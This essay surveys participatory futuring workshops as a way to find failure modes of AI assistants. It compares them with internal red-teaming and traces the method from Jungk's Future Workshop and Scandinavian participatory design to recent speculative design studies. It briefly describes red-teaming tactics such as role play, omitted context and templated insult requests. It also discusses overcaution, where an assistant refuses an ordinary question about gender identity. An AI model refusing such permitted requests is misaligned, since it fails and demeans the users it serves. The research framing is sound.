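# Participatory futuring workshops for finding failure modes of AI assistants before release

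## What is being looked for, and how developers already test

In a participatory futuring workshop, people who will use a technology or live with its effects work through structured exercises about how it could go well or badly. The method is older than modern AI, but researchers now use it to study AI assistants, which are conversational or voice systems, usually built on a large language model, that answer people or act for them. The researchers hope participants will name faults that the developer's own testers would not think to look for, and do so while there is still time to fix them.

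A user might mention being transgender while asking an assistant an ordinary question, and the assistant might reply that it cannot discuss gender identity. The reply contains no insult or dangerous instructions, so a tester with a list of forbidden outputs may well mark it as safe. But the user may take it to mean that who they are is taboo. Trans and nonbinary people have made this complaint about language models to researchers.

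### Failures, harms and who names them

A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, described precisely enough that someone could look for it. "The assistant is biased" is too vague, but "the assistant refuses health questions when the user mentions being transgender" qualifies because a tester could write fifty such questions and count the refusals.

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) define harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They also point out that catalogues of system failures help engineers inspect a technology but do much less to show who gets hurt.

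An affected group consists of people who bear the consequences of an assistant's behaviour, including people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer's assistant summarises badly. A stakeholder-defined failure mode is one that counts as a failure because the people affected say so, whether or not the developer's policy lists it. The refusal above is an example. This definition doesn't determine what the developer should do about the failure, and two affected groups may want opposite things.

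From a review of 172 articles and frameworks, mostly in computing research, Shelby and colleagues sorted harms into five kinds.

| Kind of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
| Allocative | The system withholds opportunities or resources from a group | A hiring tool ranks men's résumés above everyone else's |
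| Quality-of-service | The system works less well for some groups | A voice system misunderstands speakers from one ethnic group more often than others |
| Interpersonal | The technology damages relations between people or communities | Someone uses an assistant to help stalk a former partner |
| Social-system | The technology deepens inequality or destabilises society | False information spreads widely enough to distort public debate |

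Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds overlap. The refusal belongs to at least two, because the assistant serves one group worse and also conveys something demeaning about that group. Their review suggests how such a refusal could happen. Software that scores text for toxicity is more likely to rate a mere mention of a disability or an LGBTQ identity as toxic, partly because abusers use the same words. If an assistant used such software as a safety filter, the filter would cause the failure by blocking the sincere question along with the slur.

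The taxonomy draws on scholarly literature, so it largely omits the complaints that community groups voice outside academic journals. Its creators acknowledge this limit and warn that any such taxonomy can narrow the imagination of the people who use it.

### How internal red-teaming works

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which the US military assigned some of its own people to play the Soviet side. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice. Red-teaming is called internal when the developer's staff or contractors do it.

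Much of what outsiders know about the daily work of red-teaming comes from interviews. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews, many of them from 2023, and on observation at three public events. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. Practice varies a good deal between organisations, but the same stages recur.

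To set the scope of a test, the team decides which version of the model to test and adopts a threat model, a set of assumptions about what could go wrong and through whose actions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models released up to 2023. A few had a narrow target such as national security, but more often the organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping that a broad request would bring in varied results. OpenAI said that for GPT-4 it first guessed which areas were riskiest, then tested those and adjusted along the way.

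For red-teaming, developers pick specialists, pay crowdworkers, invite the public to an event, or use one language model to attack another. This choice determines how thoroughly testers can probe the model. In two of the six exercises, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release, but crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with whatever kind of attack worked quickly.

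Most testers probe a model by writing a prompt, reading the reply and trying again. They may play a character, or leave out context that would reveal a request is forbidden. In an early exercise, Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Singh and colleagues recount that some of them settled on a template in which they asked for an insulting word for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and then changed the group and the letter.

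*Judgement.* A person or a program compares each reply with a policy that sets out what the assistant should and should not do. Developers use the results to calculate measures such as the violation rate, which is how often the model breaks the policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it turns down a harmless request. The transgender user's experience could show up in the false refusal rate, but only if the test set included such questions. Even then, it would count as one unhelpful answer, with the same weight as a refusal to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

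*Reporting.* The team writes up its findings, engineers retrain the model or add filters, and the successful prompts often become tests for the next model. Several of the testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed also had to propose the fixes. Outsiders see little of this. Feffer and colleagues found published examples of harmful output for only three of the six exercises they studied. All six exercises revealed problems, and the developers proposed or applied remedies, but none withheld the model as a result.

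### What red-teaming covers poorly

The category list is the most obvious weak point. In the Microsoft Research essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe testers who had to improvise taxonomies of harm while the products were already being prepared for release. They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own employees to judge content and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. The comparison is plausible, but the essay is not based on a study of red teams at work.

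Ren and colleagues interviewed one tester who checked a social media company's comment-writing system against an assigned share of a keyword list, and who said that team discussions never went beyond the keywords. Another received between four and five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Those lists reflect Chinese regulation, and a laboratory elsewhere would have a different one. Working from a list should have much the same effect anywhere, because a tester who has to check for listed items will mostly report those items.

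How specialists frame the task also limits what they find, though less obviously. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Twenty of them treated the work as a search through an enormous space of possible text, and judged a method by how much of that space it covers and how often its attacks succeed. Such a method can cover a wide range of wordings and still leave whole groups of people unconsidered. Nineteen of the 22 tested single prompts, which leaves out anything that develops over a long conversation. All the interviewees had a background in computer science, fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about public test collections than about work inside the large developers.

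Adversarial testing can also miss failures that ordinary users would meet. Asked whether red-teamers behave as normal users do, one practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "We're acting like adversarial users." Red-teamers test whether a determined person can extract something bad, so they have little reason to ask the kind of plain, sincere question that was refused in the opening example.

Organisational pressure narrows the search further. Eleven of the people in Ren and colleagues' study said that testing came after the software was built, and four placed it just before public release. At that point a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise the boss was hinting that the defending team should win, to save trouble later. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since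 regulators would go after the worst offender. These individual recollections illustrate how a fault can go unreported in an organisation that has a red team, but the sample is too small to establish how common such pressure is.

The testers were also unclear about whom they were protecting. When Ren and colleagues asked, the answers ranged from teenagers in general to "only consumers" of the company's own platform. Few had any user research. One team that surveyed users learned that an older person who receives a single false weather or disaster alert is unlikely to trust the technology again. No prompt would have exposed this failure, because it lies in what the person does afterwards.

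The make-up of the team matters because people test what they know. At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, a community college student from a small town in India asked a model about her town and got only a general answer. Hardly anyone else in the room could have judged that reply. Confidentiality agreements can also lead testers to withhold what they find. Some contracted experts told Singh and colleagues that they had kept a safety problem from the company that hired them, because reporting it might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later.

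### The developers' reply

Developers and their testers already address much of this, some of it well. In each of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic evaluations seemed to have missed. The researchers also acknowledge that companies may use other methods they do not disclose, so testing may cover more than the public record shows.

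Developers also bring in outsiders. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and later set up a standing network of external testers. Anthropic and Microsoft encourage their red teams to consult specialists on particular harms, and some laboratories now have external evaluators working in-house. More than 2,000 volunteers, including children, attacked leading models at DEF CON.

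Some practitioners think that testing has already been opened too widely to untrained people. One specialist in AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues about a lack of respect for testing as a skill, and asked why anybody should trust findings from "people you pick off the street". The complaint is partly justified, because an untrained tester can mistake a one-off error for a recurring fault, or describe a real fault too vaguely for an engineer to reproduce.

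There is also an argument against longer lists. Feffer and colleagues call a risk "consentive" when people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, as with leaked private data, and "dissentive" when they do not, as with hate speech. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They think this effort is misallocated, and they connect it with models that refuse harmless requests. On that view, inviting more groups to add their grievances would make an assistant refuse more harmless requests.

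The transgender user wants less blocking, contrary to the objection's assumption that affected people would only ever ask for more. Where a risk is dissentive, somebody's judgement has to prevail, and if a developer consults nobody, its own staff's judgement prevails.

Relying on experts is a weaker answer than it seems. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the specialists who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the branch of the industry that deals with abuse on platforms. Even experts from the right field can misjudge users. An engineer at a Chinese company that was building a therapy assistant told Ren and colleagues that the company had invited psychologists to guide it. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them.

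### What "before release" means

"Before release" here means before a particular change to an AI assistant reaches the public. People use assistants every day while developers replace the underlying model and add features such as memory or a voice, and each of these changes is a release.

An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team ran a full red-teaming exercise only for major models, because doing so for every adjustment would cost too much and slow down experiments. Smaller changes can therefore be released with less scrutiny. This matters more when a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because copies then circulate beyond its control, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can correct it after launch.

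Continuous release also lets workshop participants base their guesses about the next version of an assistant on experience of the current one, since many of them already use an assistant or live with someone who does. If they describe a failure mode in general terms, developers can test later models for it too.

### Participation and futuring

In participatory design, the people who will live with a system help design it. The tradition began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, with employees whose jobs new computers would change. Its practical premise is that someone who does a job, or has a condition, knows things about it that a designer cannot get from a specification. Public red-teaming events, by comparison, usually admit people only once there is a built system to attack.

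Futuring is a family of structured exercises in which people imagine and discuss possible futures. A facilitator may ask a group to trace the consequences of a change step by step, or to react to a product that does not exist. Because the exercise does not require a working system, it can take place while the design is still easy to change. But participants may describe failures that never happen and miss those that nobody would guess without trying the product. Members of an affected group can also red-team a working assistant themselves, which avoids this problem but can only happen later in development.

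One auditor of algorithmic systems told Singh and colleagues that evaluation should include imagining how people will use a product and how it will interact with society, then studying real users after launch. A participatory futuring workshop is one way to organise the imagining and have the people with most at stake do it.

A participatory futuring workshop works if it finds failure modes of an AI assistant that affected groups would name and the developer's own red-teaming would miss. The relevant measure is added yield, meaning the failure modes that one method finds and another, applied to the same system, does not. A long list of worries from a workshop doesn't establish added yield, since the developer's testers may already have every item on it. Whether any added yield is worth having also depends on who was absent from the workshop and whether anyone with power over the product acted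 on what the participants said.

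## The Future Workshop and Scandinavian participatory design

Robert Jungk, a science journalist and bestselling author, was active in the anti-nuclear movement from the 1950s and came to see that campaigners often criticised the situation but got no further. As Bayer recounts in *Transformatives Lernen durch die Methode „Zukunftswerkstatt“ nach Robert Jungk* (2026), Jungk began to study creativity techniques and to ask how people could invent a different future. He went on to develop the Future Workshop, which takes a group from complaint through fantasy to planning.

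Jungk traced the idea to Sicily. In 1954 he went to Palermo to interview the social reformer Danilo Dolci, who was on hunger strike to draw attention to the Mafia's oppression of peasants. Farm labourers came to visit, and Dolci asked them how they would like things to be. In a 1992 interview reprinted in sowi-online's *Zukunftswerkstatt*, a German guide for teachers, Jungk recalled how quickly the labourers began to talk and invent. He had expected other people to find this easier, but educated people had more trouble using their imagination. This is one man's memory after almost forty years, but if he was right, a software company's highly educated staff would be poorly placed to do the imagining themselves.

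Jungk and Norbert Müllert, a social scientist in Berlin, turned the idea into a procedure during the 1960s and 1970s and published a handbook in 1981. *Digital Future Workshops* (Weh, Kinne and Popp, 2025) gives the motto as "turning those affected into those involved". This was provocative at a time when experts planned nuclear power stations and large housing estates with little public say. *The Future Workshop* (Apel, 2004) describes the original users as citizen groups with few resources who wanted a part in decisions, while *Future workshops* (Troxler and Kuhnt, 2007) emphasizes socially excluded people.

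### Unions and computers in Scandinavia

Scandinavian trade unions turned to participation because employers were bringing computers into their members' workplaces. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with researchers led by the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study how planning and control systems would affect metalworkers. The researchers first planned to write reports, but later decided that the project's results would be the actions the union took because of it, locally or nationally. Union branches studied the systems at their own plants and drew up demands. Norwegian unions and employers then signed agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and let them elect "data stewards" to deal with management about them.

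DEMOS, a Swedish project of the later 1970s, took a similar approach at a newspaper, a locomotive repair shop, a metal factory and a department store. Local unions learned to question management's plans. But they were mostly reacting to systems that suppliers had already built, so they could resist or bargain over a design but had no design of their own.

In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from Sweden and Denmark set out to specify computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The researchers began with the diagrams that system designers normally use, but the typographers had trouble understanding them. The work went better once the group built mock-ups from plywood, cardboard and paper, which let a typographer act out making up a page. They used a labelled, empty cardboard box as the laser printer. The Stockholm newspaper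 *Aftonbladet* later tried out a system based partly on this work, but the system did not spread widely.

The two traditions met in Denmark. A Danish edition of Jungk and Müllert's handbook appeared in 1984. The reading list in *Future Workshop*, an Aalborg University student handout, includes an article from the same year on workshops for unemployed teachers. Danish computer scientists also adopted the method as a way to start designing a system.

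### The workshop, phase by phase

Advice on workshop size and length varies widely. Bayer recommends at most 20 to 25 participants with two facilitators, Weh and colleagues suggest 5 to 20 people, and Aalborg University allows for 50 or 60. The guide on sowi-online recommends two or three days. Bayer treats one day as normal for a thorough workshop and reports that longer ones have almost disappeared for lack of time and money. Three or four hours is possible, and Weh and colleagues allow as little as ninety minutes, but facilitators of these short versions cut back the creative parts and keep to what seems feasible.

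During preparation, the facilitators and whoever commissioned the workshop decide on the question and whom to invite. The participants can still reword the question. Weh and colleagues advise facilitators to speak to participants well beforehand, partly to learn about hierarchies in the group. On the day, the facilitators briefly introduce the topic. Bayer warns against turning this into a lecture, since the workshop should draw on what the participants know. The facilitators also announce three rules: everything matters, everyone gets to speak and everything goes on record.

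In the critique phase, participants say what is wrong with things as they are. HIIG's *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a manual from a Berlin institute for internet research, tells them to start from their own subjective concerns. They call out or write down short points, which the facilitators put up on the wall, and nobody may dispute anyone else's point until the discussion afterwards. Each participant then gets a few votes, typically three sticky dots, to place beside the complaints that matter most. According to Bayer, this leaves two to four problem areas.

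The fantasy phase starts by turning each remaining complaint into its opposite. "Nobody tells us anything" might become "everyone knows what is going on". Facilitators try to change the mood with games, music or different lighting. sowi-online also recommends face paint, because people who look unlike themselves may find it easier to step out of their usual roles. Participants may ask for clarification but may not object that an idea is impossible. Groups of three to five then develop the ideas into a scheme, a picture or a short performance. In a weekend workshop, complaints may take up Friday evening and fantasy all of Saturday.

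In the implementation phase, the facilitators reintroduce criticism. The group asks whether anyone has tried something similar, what the idea would need, and what could stand in its way. One format in sowi-online's guide is a mock trial, with advocates for and against each proposal and the remaining participants as the jury. The group then picks one or more ideas and writes a plan. In ICJA's *Future workshop*, a training page from a German volunteering organisation, the plan has to state who will do what by when. Weh and colleagues want the plan to be precise enough that participants can take the first steps as soon as the workshop ends.

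| Phase | What the group works on | Main restriction | Output | What it offers a search for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The question and who should be there | No lecture | An agreed question | Limits on what anyone will think to mention |
| Critique | What is wrong now | No disputing a complaint | Two to four problem areas, plus the full record | Grievances |
| Fantasy | What would be ideal | No objections | Worked-up visions | Wishes, which imply standards that a system could fall short of |
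| Implementation | What could be done | Ideas must face practical tests | A plan with names and dates | Barriers, including conflicts between wishes |

Voting eliminates most of the grievances raised in the critique phase. This is sensible if the group has to agree on a project, but a vote favours complaints that many people share, and a serious failure may affect only one person in the room. Anyone using the method to look for failure modes should therefore work from the full record of grievances rather than the winning themes.

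### A library as a warehouse

The best-known account of the method in systems design is "Generating Visions", a chapter by the Danish computer scientists Finn Kensing and Kim Halskov Madsen in Greenbaum and Kyng's *Design at Work* (1991). Their example is a workshop with the staff of a public library. In the critique phase, the staff discussed problems in their present work before anyone discussed what a computer system should do. This order matters because a designer who starts by asking for "requirements" tends to hear about small improvements to the existing system.

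Kensing and Madsen combined the workshop with a method they called metaphorical design, in which people describe their workplace as if it were something else. They might describe a library as a warehouse, a store or a meeting place. In a warehouse, finding and moving the stock matters most, so a misplaced book is a serious fault. A store has to display its goods and attract customers, so a catalogue that works only for people who already know the title would look inadequate. Someone who thinks of the library as a meeting place will ask whether a new system would leave visitors any reason to talk to the staff or each other.

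Each description brings out a different set of possible faults in the same system, so metaphors are useful for finding failures as well as for generating visions. The same technique would work with an AI assistant, which people might treat as a receptionist, a reference book or a colleague. A receptionist, for example, can fail by repeating private information, which a reference book cannot do. But facilitators usually choose the metaphors, and a group that thinks only about warehouses will find only the faults a warehouse can have. The chapter explains and illustrates the technique, but Kensing and Madsen did not run a second group without metaphors, so they could not tell how many of the ideas would have come up anyway.

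### An invented example with an AI assistant

Suppose a housing association is planning an assistant that will take tenants' repair requests by phone and chat. It holds a one-day Future Workshop with fourteen tenants, two of its call-centre staff and a repair contractor. This example, including the results, is invented.

While preparing, the facilitators learn that some tenants are afraid of being marked down as troublemakers. They ask the association's managers to stay away until the afternoon. They also replace the association's question, "What should our new assistant do?", with "What happens when something breaks in your flat?", because every tenant can answer that.

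In the critique phase, tenants fill a wall with notes. They write that they have to explain the same fault to a new person each time they call, that nobody believes them about damp, and that contractors report jobs as finished without having turned up. One woman writes that the text messages confirming an appointment still go to her former husband, whose name is on the tenancy, so he knows when she will be home. When the group votes with dots, the first three complaints get nearly all of them and hers gets two.

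In the fantasy phase, the group restates the winning complaints as their positive opposites. They imagine that no one ever has to explain a problem twice, that the association takes tenants at their word, and that a job is finished when the tenant agrees it is. One small group acts out an assistant that remembers every fault in the building since 1970 and wakes the contractor at night.

The difficulties emerge in the implementation phase. A call-centre worker explains that the assistant will know about repairs only from the contractor's own job records. The contractor adds that he gets paid when he marks a job as closed. Someone else points out that an assistant with a perfect memory would remember what tenants had mentioned about their health, and could repeat it to whoever called next from the same flat. The group plans for the association to ask tenants to confirm each repair, and a call-centre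 worker agrees to take this plan to the managers by the end of the month.

By the end, the record contains at least three failure modes specific enough to test. The assistant may tell a tenant that a repair is complete because the contractor has closed the job. It may reveal one tenant's medical details to another member of the household. It may send appointment times to someone the tenant is hiding from. Only the first was a main theme. The second came from a wish that everyone liked. The third is probably the most dangerous, but participants did not select it in the morning vote.

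None of the tenants needed to know how a language model works. But the complaint about unfinished repairs was originally about people, and it became a prediction about the assistant only when the call-centre worker explained which records the assistant would read. Without someone who knew the planned system, the workshop would have produced only a list of complaints about the phone line.

### Why designers might miss what participants notice

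The Scandinavian researchers had reasons to expect that workers would see problems that designers overlooked. One was tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A typographer can see that a page is unbalanced and correct it, but may leave this out when describing the job because it doesn't feel like a step. A designer who works from that description will then build a tool that doesn't allow for it.

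If knowledge is tacit, though, people may not be able to state it when asked in a meeting. The UTOPIA group addressed this with mock-ups. Someone who handles a cardboard screen and reaches for a tool that isn't there has found a fault without needing a theory of page layout. Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, who both worked on the project, argued in another chapter of *Design at Work* that mock-ups are also cheap to change, and that people feel free to criticise them because nobody mistakes a cardboard box for a finished product.

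The other reason is mutual learning. Designers learn about the work while workers learn what the technology could do, and each side needs the other's knowledge to ask sensible questions. *Design Considerations for Data Daemons* (Toussaint, Kudina and colleagues, 2021) notes that users without technical expertise "may not know what they want without knowing what is possible". For the same reason, they may not know what to fear. The call-centre worker in the invented example supplied this missing knowledge and learned in return why tenants did not trust the word "completed".

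All of this evidence comes from case reports. Most accounts of the Norwegian and Swedish projects and UTOPIA were written by the people who ran them, who already believed in worker participation. They describe convincing episodes, such as the typographers' difficulty with the diagrams, but they did not compare designers who worked with users to designers who worked without them and count the problems each group missed. The Future Workshop literature has much the same limitation. Bayer, who runs such workshops and thinks well of them, bases the case for them on facilitators' experience and documentation, and acknowledges that there is still no research on whether, or under what conditions, they change how participants think. Finding faults is a different outcome, but if nobody has measured the main claimed benefit, there are unlikely to be good measurements of a side benefit. Experiments on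 brainstorming also give some reason to doubt that people produce more ideas in a group than alone.

In Bayer's reports from schools, pupils could discuss everyday school life from experience, but they needed some background to discuss climate protection at school. Each class therefore attended a session on the climate crisis about a week before the workshop. By the day of the workshop, the pupils had forgotten much of it, and the facilitators had to go over it again. Users of an AI assistant similarly know their own lives far better than any developer does, but they may not know that an assistant can invent a source or carry a detail over from an earlier conversation.

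Trust also affects the results. In one of Bayer's workshops, the pupils at first answered the request for criticism with jokes, and turned serious only after a teacher encouraged them. Bayer's explanation is that people who expect consequences keep their criticism superficial. An AI company's staff would bring the technical knowledge that mutual learning requires, but some participants might hold back in front of them.

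Mock-ups are also harder to make for an assistant than for a newspaper layout tool. A cardboard screen can show where the buttons are but not how a language model will answer an unexpected question. A facilitator playing the assistant would make human mistakes and probably wouldn't confidently invent a court case, as a model might. Such mock-ups can reveal that an assistant would fit badly into somebody's day, but finding the model's own errors requires a working model. Developers can now set up a rough working version quickly, so participants can try it before imagining a better or worse one.

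### A method for getting past complaints

Someone who wants a list of failure modes is interested in the workshop's critique phase, which Jungk wanted participants to move beyond, and would be tempted to stop before what he considered the real work. Weh and colleagues describe the original purpose as openly normative, since the workshop was meant to improve human life through projects that people carry out together. Participants identify failures along the way, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the list is complete or that the entries are precise.

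The critique phase produces keywords on a wall, and a complaint like "it never listens" is too vague for a tester to look for. Turning it into a failure mode would require asking when this happened and what the person had asked for. But the schedule is tight, and Bayer notes that facilitators sometimes have to cut off an interesting debate to get through all three phases. The ban on disputing complaints protects quiet participants, but it also means that a misunderstanding about the technology can stay on the wall next to a real fault.

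In the introduction to Weh and colleagues' book, Popp objects more bluntly that Future Workshops are planning and moderation methods, and that people who call them research methods are wrong. A research method would need a way to choose participants, a rule for deciding when two complaints are the same, and a way to check whether another group would say similar things. Researchers can add all of these, but then the evidence comes from these additions as much as from the workshop.

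Kensing and Madsen thought the method suited people who share a problem, a wish to change it and some means of doing so. The Norwegian metalworkers met all three conditions. Users of a general-purpose assistant are scattered, often have little in common, and lack the bargaining power that a union gave its members. The implementation phase may leave them with a plan that no participant can carry out. Bayer describes a workshop where teachers were discouraged by long experience of bureaucratic obstacles, which weighed heavily on the process.

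These objections do not justify keeping only the critique phase. People who have put up with bad service for years may no longer think of it as a fault, and asking what they would like instead can help them notice it again. Trying to make a wish practical can also expose conflicts that participants had missed. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at a workshop on the future of openly shared AI models, which combined futures exercises with participatory design. Four disagreements emerged as participants turned their shared hopes into actions, including one over whether openness should be mandatory or depend on conditions. The participants were leaders from several sectors discussing policy, so the workshop is not evidence about what ordinary users would find wrong with an assistant. It does suggest that if the workshop had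 stopped at wishes, the participants would have seemed to agree more than they did.

### Recent adaptations

Some adaptations change little besides the setting. Weh and colleagues moved the workshop online in spring 2020 and spread it over an eight-week course on sustainability projects at universities. Thirty-five students from sixteen universities completed the course as an extra activity, and another 28 took it for credit at the University of Wuppertal. They also treat the move from fantasy to planning as a separate phase, called translation, because participants find it hard to get from a utopia to a project in one step.

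Toussaint and colleagues ran an online Future Workshop on how people could manage their personal data ethically. The participants were eleven researchers of ten nationalities, some of whom considered themselves non-experts on the subject. They had trouble imagining anything very different from current practice, in which ethics is at best an afterthought. They also had quite different ideas of what "data" and "ethics" meant, which made it hard to build a fantasy together.

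The team responded by inventing the Data Daemon, an artificial companion that belongs to one person and looks after their data. The name refers both to the background programs that computer scientists call daemons and to the animal-shaped souls in Philip Pullman's novels. In follow-up meetings, participants wrote and rewrote short stories about three imaginary owners, a method called design fiction, which is related to speculative design. The stories gave the group something definite to discuss, and from them they drew general requirements, such as that a daemon should support personal choice and be accountable to its owner.

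A Data Daemon resembles an AI assistant that acts for its user, so the stories could help identify ways such assistants fail. They describe few failures because the group was imagining an ideal. Pippa, a young professional who suffers from migraines, has a daemon that combines her health data with weather forecasts and guides her to a quiet seat on the bus. The story presents it as a benefit that her health insurer and employer pay for, and Pippa is confident that her employer will never see her sensitive data. A suspicious reader would ask whom the daemon will serve when the insurer wants something that Pippa does not. Maria, who finds digital technology bewildering, can take back control from her daemon whenever she likes, but would need help to learn how. Neither story explores the failure it hints at, but a further round in which participants tried to make the daemons go wrong would probably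 have caught both.

*Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with such a round, called adversarial futuring. The method builds on adversarial design, the practice of making objects that provoke political disagreement, rather than on Jungk, though its steps can be compared with his. Participants draw cards and write a story about a person and a machine. They ask what could go wrong in the story and choose one problem. Then they split into designers, who propose a technical fix, and policymakers, who propose a rule. Each side tries to defeat the other's proposal. The policymakers write a rule that appears to address the problem but undermines the design, while the designers invent a product that obeys the rule but does new harm. Both sides then revise their proposals.

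Yu and colleagues tried this for about two hours with twelve researchers who study how people interact with self-driving vehicles. One group imagined a street-cleaning vehicle that had adopted a seven-year-old boy, and worried about fights between them. The group's policymakers proposed subsidies for manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with people. Its designers then added a button for switching off the recording of conflicts, so a manufacturer could comply with the rule and report few conflicts however many occurred. The policymakers responded by requiring every vehicle to carry a government program for detecting conflict, which raised the problem of state surveillance. The other group imagined a patrol car that tried to enforce the law on a corrupt police officer. When its policymakers required officers to pass a test before operating such a car, the designers added a hand scanner,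 which could confirm an officer's identity but not how he had behaved since the test.

In both groups, the remedies moved the harm to other people or to a later time. Jungk's format has no step for discovering this. In its implementation phase, participants consider whether an idea is feasible, but not what would happen once somebody carried it out, which they examine in the adversarial round. This matters for AI assistants because many of their failures come from safeguards. A group asked to defeat an abuse filter by following it to the letter might have predicted the refusal to discuss gender identity.

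The trial was small, and Yu and colleagues call it preliminary. It had no comparison group, and all the participants were specialists in the technology under discussion, so it shows what experts can do with the format. Playing a policymaker who writes a deliberately harmful rule may suit academics better than people who have lived under such a rule. Like Toussaint and colleagues, Yu and colleagues relied on fiction to help participants think beyond the present. One participant said the backstories kept even silly ideas tied to realistic argument. The loophole in the subsidy scheme supports this, since it would work just as well against a company that reports its own safety incidents.

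## Older adults speculate about home voice assistants

The trial of adversarial futuring involved only specialists. Estrada and colleagues (2024), in *They Make Us Old Before We're Old*, instead ran a workshop with 13 older people at a senior centre in San Francisco. The participants speculated about a voice assistant for the home, similar to Amazon's Alexa, that would help older people look after their health. The researchers were still building the assistant and wanted to identify its ethical problems early enough to take them into account during development.

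### Speculative design and who does the speculating

The workshop drew on speculative design, in which designers make fictional products or scenarios to provoke discussion of what a technology could mean. For example, a designer might build a convincing appliance that nobody intends to sell and ask visitors whether they would want to live with it. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, the designers most closely associated with the approach, wanted to "open up all sorts of possibilities" for people to debate, so that a group could settle on the future it preferred (quoted in Lu, Wikstrom and Dillahunt, *Contamination, Otherness, and Negotiating Bottom-Up Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Participatory Speculative Design*, 2024). They were not trying to predict anything. Speculative designers also consider improbable futures if these could teach them something, as Sanchez, Wang and colleagues point out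 in *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a review of how researchers in human-computer interaction think about the future. Considering improbable futures is useful when looking for failures, since a serious fault may be unlikely.

Critics objected that a small group of experts did all the speculating. In Lu and colleagues' summary, these designers relied on their own expertise, knew little about the lives of the people most affected, and did not invite them to take part. Designers first responded by exhibiting their fictional products, but visitors could only react to what a designer had already imagined. The critics' concern also matters for finding failure modes, because a designer who has never depended on a paid caregiver is unlikely to invent a story in which the caregiver steals.

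In participatory speculative design, members of the affected communities invent the futures themselves. For example, Lu and colleagues spent five weeks online with 24 working-class people from Detroit to imagine alternatives to the local economy.

In *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) reviewed 32 projects published between 2014 and 2024 and found four typical ways of running them. In two of the four, researchers still created most of the imagined futures and participants responded to them. The review also suggests that the format affects the results. Projects that produced objects tended to identify specific risks, such as privacy breaches, while those that produced written scenarios more often identified broader implications or conflicts between values. The set of projects was small, and the reviewers relied on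 each project's own description of its findings. If the pattern holds, asking participants to make objects is a better way to find failure modes than asking them to write scenarios.

### The method, step by step

So and colleagues adapted their procedure from *A Workshop-Based Method for Navigating Value Tensions in Collectively Speculated Worlds*, by Haghighi, Jörke and colleagues (2023), who refined it over seven workshops with 113 participants of varying kinds and levels of expertise. It combines speculative and participatory design with role play and with exercises for working out who has a stake in a technology and what they value. The original takes six hours. Because the senior centre thought this too long for one sitting, So and colleagues divided it into four 90-minute sessions, with a rest day in the middle of the week.

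On the first day, participants used craft materials to alter Toilet Buddy, a deliberately provocative smart toilet for the senior centre that would analyse users' waste, recommend diets and chat with anyone who needed to vent. Facilitators added constraints, such as using only magic or only the technology of a hundred years ago. They presented the toilet as hypothetical so that people would feel free to reject it, and two participants proposed smashing it with a hammer. Only afterwards did the facilitators reveal that similar products exist.

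The facilitators then introduced the main scenario, a device that could talk like a human. In the scenario, a doctor has programmed the device to ask about the user's health and send back the information it collects. It also gives personal recommendations and keeps the user company. Each team listed where people might use such a device and who would be involved.

On the second day, teams voted on one another's ideas, which left each team with a single setting and use. Two teams worked on an older person living alone, and the third on helping someone find their way and meet people in a hotel or on a cruise ship. The teams then used the Tarot Cards of Tech, a deck of printed prompts, to help them list possible good and bad consequences.

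On the third day, participants built changes to the device in response to the bad consequences they had listed. On the fourth day, they played a role-playing game. One team member described the situation using details from their own life, then drew one card with a good consequence and one with a bad consequence. The team sorted the people involved by which card would matter more to each. Everyone then designed a change that would keep the benefit and either warn people of the harm or protect them from it.

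Stanford HCI's public collection *collective speculation* has materials from both projects, including the slides, cards and surveys, so another group could run much the same workshop on a different assistant.

### The centre and its members

The Curry Senior Center is in the Tenderloin, a neighbourhood with a long history of LGBTQ activism and high rates of poverty and drug use. Its staff spent four months helping the researchers adapt the workshop. They had the researchers enlarge the print and simplify the wording. They also recruited the participants, many of whom had taken the centre's technology classes in the same room.

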